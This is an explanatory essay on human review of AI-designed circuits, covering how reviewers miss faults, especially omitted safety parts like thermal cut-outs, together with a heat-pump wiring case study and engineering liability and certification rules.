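People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the general public and people at the US Military Academy, who made their own identification before receiving an AI's advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The pathologists were also reluctant to change their minds, whether or not the AI was right.

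In these last two studies, people had already formed an opinion before they saw the AI's. Someone reviewing a finished schematic usually hasn't, so the results may make circuit review look safer than it is. Reviewers can form their own opinion first by writing down what each pin should connect to before they look at the model's netlist. For the heater controller, they can also list the protection parts they expect, so that they notice if the cut-out is missing. The military study tested whether people followed bad advice but not whether they noticed omissions, which are among the most dangerous faults in a mains circuit.

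### What survives a review

Suppose a design has five faults and a reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each one. On average, the reviewer misses one fault (5 × 0.2 = 1). A second, equally good and fully independent reviewer finds 80% of what is left, reducing the average to 0.2. The table repeats the calculation for weaker reviewers, including the two averages from software.

| Chance of finding each fault | Left after one reviewer | Left after two independent reviewers | Chance that two reviewers find all five |
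|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 3.3 | 2.2 | 6% |
| 57% | 2.2 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 82% |

Even with two good reviewers, nearly one such design in five has a fault. Real reviewers also aren't independent, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose four of the five faults are ordinary ones, such as a reversed diode, and each reviewer finds 95% of those. The fifth is a missing thermal cut-out, which each reviewer has only a 20% chance of noticing. One reviewer still finds 80% of the faults on average and leaves one. But adding a second reviewer reduces that only to 0.65 faults, instead of the 0.2 expected if every fault had an 80% chance of being found. Nearly all of what remains is the missing cut-out, the fault most likely to burn the house down.

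An experiment with software testers shows how large this effect can be. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 30 people used a language model to help them look for 38 known defects, nearly all of them planted. Each person found 6.5 on average, or 17%. If every defect had been equally easy to find and the testers had worked independently, the chance of all 30 missing a given defect would have been 0.83³⁰, or about 0.4%, and the group would have had roughly an 87% chance of finding all 38. Instead, the group found 33, and all 30 people missed the other five.

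AI reviewers can miss the same errors too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information. Biro's doctors also missed many omissions, but no more often than other errors, so a person and an AI might catch more errors together than two AIs would. That is a guess from two very different tasks, but it would take little effort to act on.

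Adding reviewers helps only up to a point. *Simulation-Based Risk Reduction for Planning Inspections* (2014) describes a computer model of software inspection in which the number of defects found hardly rose beyond seven inspectors, because each new one mostly found what the others already had. For a home project, the most anyone can arrange is probably one competent reviewer and a second with a different background, such as an electrician for the mains side.

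Two reviewers can also roughly estimate how many faults they have both missed, provided they don't share their findings until both have finished. Suppose the first finds six faults and the second finds five, three of which are the same. The second has then found half of the faults on the first reviewer's list. If the second reviewer's five faults are also about half of all the faults, there are about ten in total. Together the reviewers have found eight, so about two remain. The estimate is too low when some faults are hard for everyone to find. It is useful mainly as a warning, since two competent reviewers whose lists barely overlap have probably both missed a lot.

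### Rarer faults and faster designs

As models improve, reviewers will more often read a whole design and find nothing wrong. Experiments that imitate airport baggage screening have shown that people tend to miss a larger share of the items they are looking for when those items are rare. A reviewer who has approved 20 good circuits from the same model may well skim the 21st.

Skimming can be a sensible use of time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer a company's accounts and told it that checking a line took 3 minutes and that missing an error would waste 10 hours. Checking all nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, though not exactly as the paper's theory predicted. The reviewer was a Claude model, so the experiment is only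 indirect evidence about people.

The same calculation applies to circuits. Suppose a thorough review takes four hours and finds every fault. If a fault in a sensor board would waste 20 hours, the review is worthwhile when more than one design in five is faulty. If a fault in a heater could burn down a house, and someone values that loss at 20,000 hours of work, the review is worthwhile when more than one design in 5,000 has such a fault. A model's good record is therefore a reason to relax review of the sensor board, but not of the heater.

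Human review is also slow, and a person can now request designs far faster than anyone can read them. The 2016 survey puts the best pace for inspecting documents at roughly one 300-word page an hour, and Dumont and colleagues describe manual review as thorough but laborious. Claude took about half an hour to design Svensson's synthesizer module, including the software.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that reviewers at institutions in this position keep approving work at the usual rate, but approve some of it in batches or judge it by the submitter's reputation. The paper doesn't measure this, but it could plausibly happen at a small company that asks one engineer to sign off on ten AI-designed boards a week. Chip companies avoid the problem by planning for the work of checking. According to *Controlling Context* (2025), checking takes more than half of the effort in chip design, and the accuracy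 of the result depends on the whole system of checks rather than on any one tool or person.

Less attentive reviewers don't necessarily mean more accidents, because the total also depends on how many designs are faulty and how many devices people build. Suppose people build 1,000 mains-powered devices, 10% of the designs have a dangerous fault, and reviewers catch 80% of those. Twenty dangerous devices get built. If better models cut the share of faulty designs to 1% and complacent reviewers catch only half of them, five get built. But if easier design also leads ten times as many people to build devices, the number rises to 50, even though each device is less likely to be dangerous than before.

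### An expert and an AI wire a heat pump

Gass's *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* shows what a competent reviewer contributed to the design of the electrical supply for two outdoor heat pump units at a house in the United States. An AI tool suggested circuit breakers, wire and cable, and a person who knew the electrical code questioned each choice.

| Item | AI's first suggestion | Final design |
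|---|---|---|
| Breaker for the smaller unit | 20 A | 25 A |
| Breaker for the larger unit | 25 A | 30 A |
| Wire | 12-gauge copper | 10-gauge copper, which is thicker |
| Cable | Ordinary indoor cable | Wires rated for wet places, in conduit |

In some answers, the AI also suggested single-pole breakers, which disconnect only one wire. The heat pumps run on 240 V from two live wires, so after a single-pole breaker trips, the other wire stays live and can shock someone who thinks the power is off. The single-pole breakers and the indoor cable were the clearest hazards, and both would have been easy to miss because the heat pumps would have run normally.

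The AI corrected its suggestions once the person supplied missing facts, such as that the equipment was outdoors, but it didn't ask for them. Gass describes the first suggestions as plausible for a typical house, which made them easy to accept. Someone who didn't know that outdoor wiring needs different cable would have had no reason to mention where the equipment was.

The expert may also have corrected things that weren't wrong. Gass adds 25% to the manufacturer's minimum current when choosing the wire, but that minimum normally includes the margin already. With the better cable, the thinner wire might have been acceptable for the larger unit, whose minimum is 22 A. If so, the correction only used a little extra copper. The breaker ratings in the final design are the manufacturer's maximum, and a breaker with a lower rating isn't dangerous, though it may trip too often. Gass reports one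 installation, with dialogue reconstructed afterwards, and doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer would usually catch.

### When nobody competent is there

Many people who ask a chatbot for a circuit don't know an engineer. King and colleagues expect their users to know what a device should do but to need someone with hardware knowledge to get the schematic right. In their tests, larger circuits failed more often. The usual faults were missing support parts, wrong values and the like, which a beginner is least able to judge.

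Asking the AI more questions helps only if the person can recognise a good answer. *Chat Debugging* analysed 17 conversations from a practical exam in which third-year engineering students had 30 minutes to find a planted fault. One student's circuit lacked the resistors that set a transistor's working voltage. ChatGPT listed four possible causes, and the fourth was right, but the student kept looking for a bad connection and ran out of time. Another student had wired the board correctly but had a wrong setting on the measuring instrument. Given a photograph, ChatGPT identified the wiring as the fault and gave its confidence as 99%.

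These students volunteered to use AI and share their conversations, so they may not be typical. But even with laboratory equipment and years of training, some asked the AI what their circuit was supposed to do. Almost all of the AI's factual errors came after it was given a picture, which is another reason to type out the connections instead.

Better tools can make up for some of the knowledge a user lacks. *Wire Your Way* (Lertjaturaphat, Rhee and colleagues, 2026) presents WireWay, which connects a chatbot to a circuit-drawing program and a breadboard with a light beside each row. The chatbot reads the schematic, so the user doesn't have to describe it, and can light up the row where a wire belongs. It can also suggest a test, such as measuring the voltage at a certain point, and interpret the result.

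The researchers gave 12 people a partly finished circuit with deliberate faults, including wrong resistor values and a backwards LED, and asked them to fix it and replace the sensor. Nine succeeded within 55 minutes. Of the other three, two couldn't design the pair of resistors that the new sensor needed and one misread the coloured bands on a resistor. The researchers excluded a 13th participant because the AI had failed to point out a fault. Excluding that person is reasonable in a test of how people use a tool, but the AI's failure matters to anyone relying on it to find faults. Counting that person as a failure would make the result nine out of 13.

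WireWay helped participants place wires and find ordinary mistakes in a low-voltage circuit. All of them had some training in building electronics, and the study didn't test mains circuits or missing safety parts. One participant, with 13 years' experience, distrusted the chatbot's resistor value and had to change the resistor several times, whereas a beginner might have blamed the sensor.

A beginner with no reviewer can still learn a lot from low-voltage projects. For mains equipment, a second chatbot and a careful reading of the parts list don't replace a human reviewer. The builder might find one through a local makerspace or by paying an engineer.

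### People make mistakes too

It would be unfair to compare a language model with a perfect engineer, because people often make mistakes even with a correct design in front of them. Before building WireWay, its designers asked 12 people to build a lamp from a beginner's book, using the published schematic and the internet but no chatbot. Only four succeeded. The others mistook one type of LED for another, wired the light sensors wrongly, used unsuitable resistors or made errors in the code. This result can't be compared directly with the later one, in which nine out of 12 succeeded, because the task was different, the second group didn't have to write any code and three people took part in both studies.

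Models can also catch human errors, as they did for the SQLServerCentral writer who had left a transistor off a shopping list. Asking three chatbots to check the list was a clear improvement on the writer's usual method, which was to buy several similar parts and see which ones burned out. In the software testing experiment, people with a language model found an average of 6.5 of the 38 defects, compared with 3.7 for those without one.

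This argument is mostly right for low-voltage hobby circuits. Without a chatbot, hobbyists would often follow a tutorial they only half understood, so the model probably prevents more damage than it causes. The argument is much weaker for mains equipment, because a model can be more reliable than the average hobbyist and still lead more hobbyists into danger by encouraging them to build it. Without a chatbot, many people would never have tried to build a heater controller and would have bought a certified heater instead.

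### Who answers for the result

Using AI doesn't relieve a professional engineer of responsibility for a design. In 2024, the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered the case of an engineer who had used AI drafting tools to prepare plans and then given them only a cursory review. The plans left out safety features that local rules required. The board accepted the use of AI but found that the engineer had misused it. An engineer who signs and seals plans is supposed to have directed and checked the work behind them.

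Signing off a design makes an engineer answerable if it causes harm, but it doesn't find faults, and an engineer with 20 schematics to approve by Friday can easily sign without checking them properly. To find out whether the engineer checked a design, a client can ask which version of the netlist they read, how long it took, and which datasheet page settled a particular connection. An engineer who did the work can answer in a minute. The client can also ask what the engineer didn't check, because a specialist in circuit boards may have looked at the relay driver and assumed that someone else would deal with the mains wiring.

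In the United States, shops usually expect a mains appliance to carry the mark of an independent laboratory, such as UL, which tests samples of the finished product. For a heater, the laboratory disables a control and runs the heater to see whether it overheats, which tests the rule that one fault must not cause injury. This is stronger evidence than any reading of the schematic, because the laboratory tests the object itself. In the European Union, the CE mark on a heater is generally the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets the rules, and no outside body has to test it.

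A certificate covers only the version the laboratory examined. If a company later asks a model to replace an unavailable relay, the new circuit may need another assessment, even if only one line of the netlist changes. Using certified parts doesn't make the whole product certified either, because a heater controller can contain an approved power supply and relay and still have no cut-out.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets a person injured by a defective product claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The person must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. A company that sells a dangerous heater controller therefore can't escape liability just by showing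 that a language model designed it or that an engineer reviewed it carefully.

The directive also counts software as a product, along with digital files that control the machines used to make physical objects. These may include the files that a circuit-board factory uses, so a company that sells AI-generated board files could be liable for a defect in them. A wiring list in a chatbot's reply looks more like information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. Courts haven't yet decided how to classify an AI-designed circuit, so someone who builds a dangerous one can't count on recovering money from the company behind the model.

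The directive covers commercial supply, so it probably doesn't apply to a hobbyist who builds a heater controller at home or gives one to a friend. If the friend is hurt, the hobbyist may still be liable for carelessness under national law, and a court could well ask why nobody competent checked the circuit. A hobbyist injured by their own controller may have nobody to claim compensation from.
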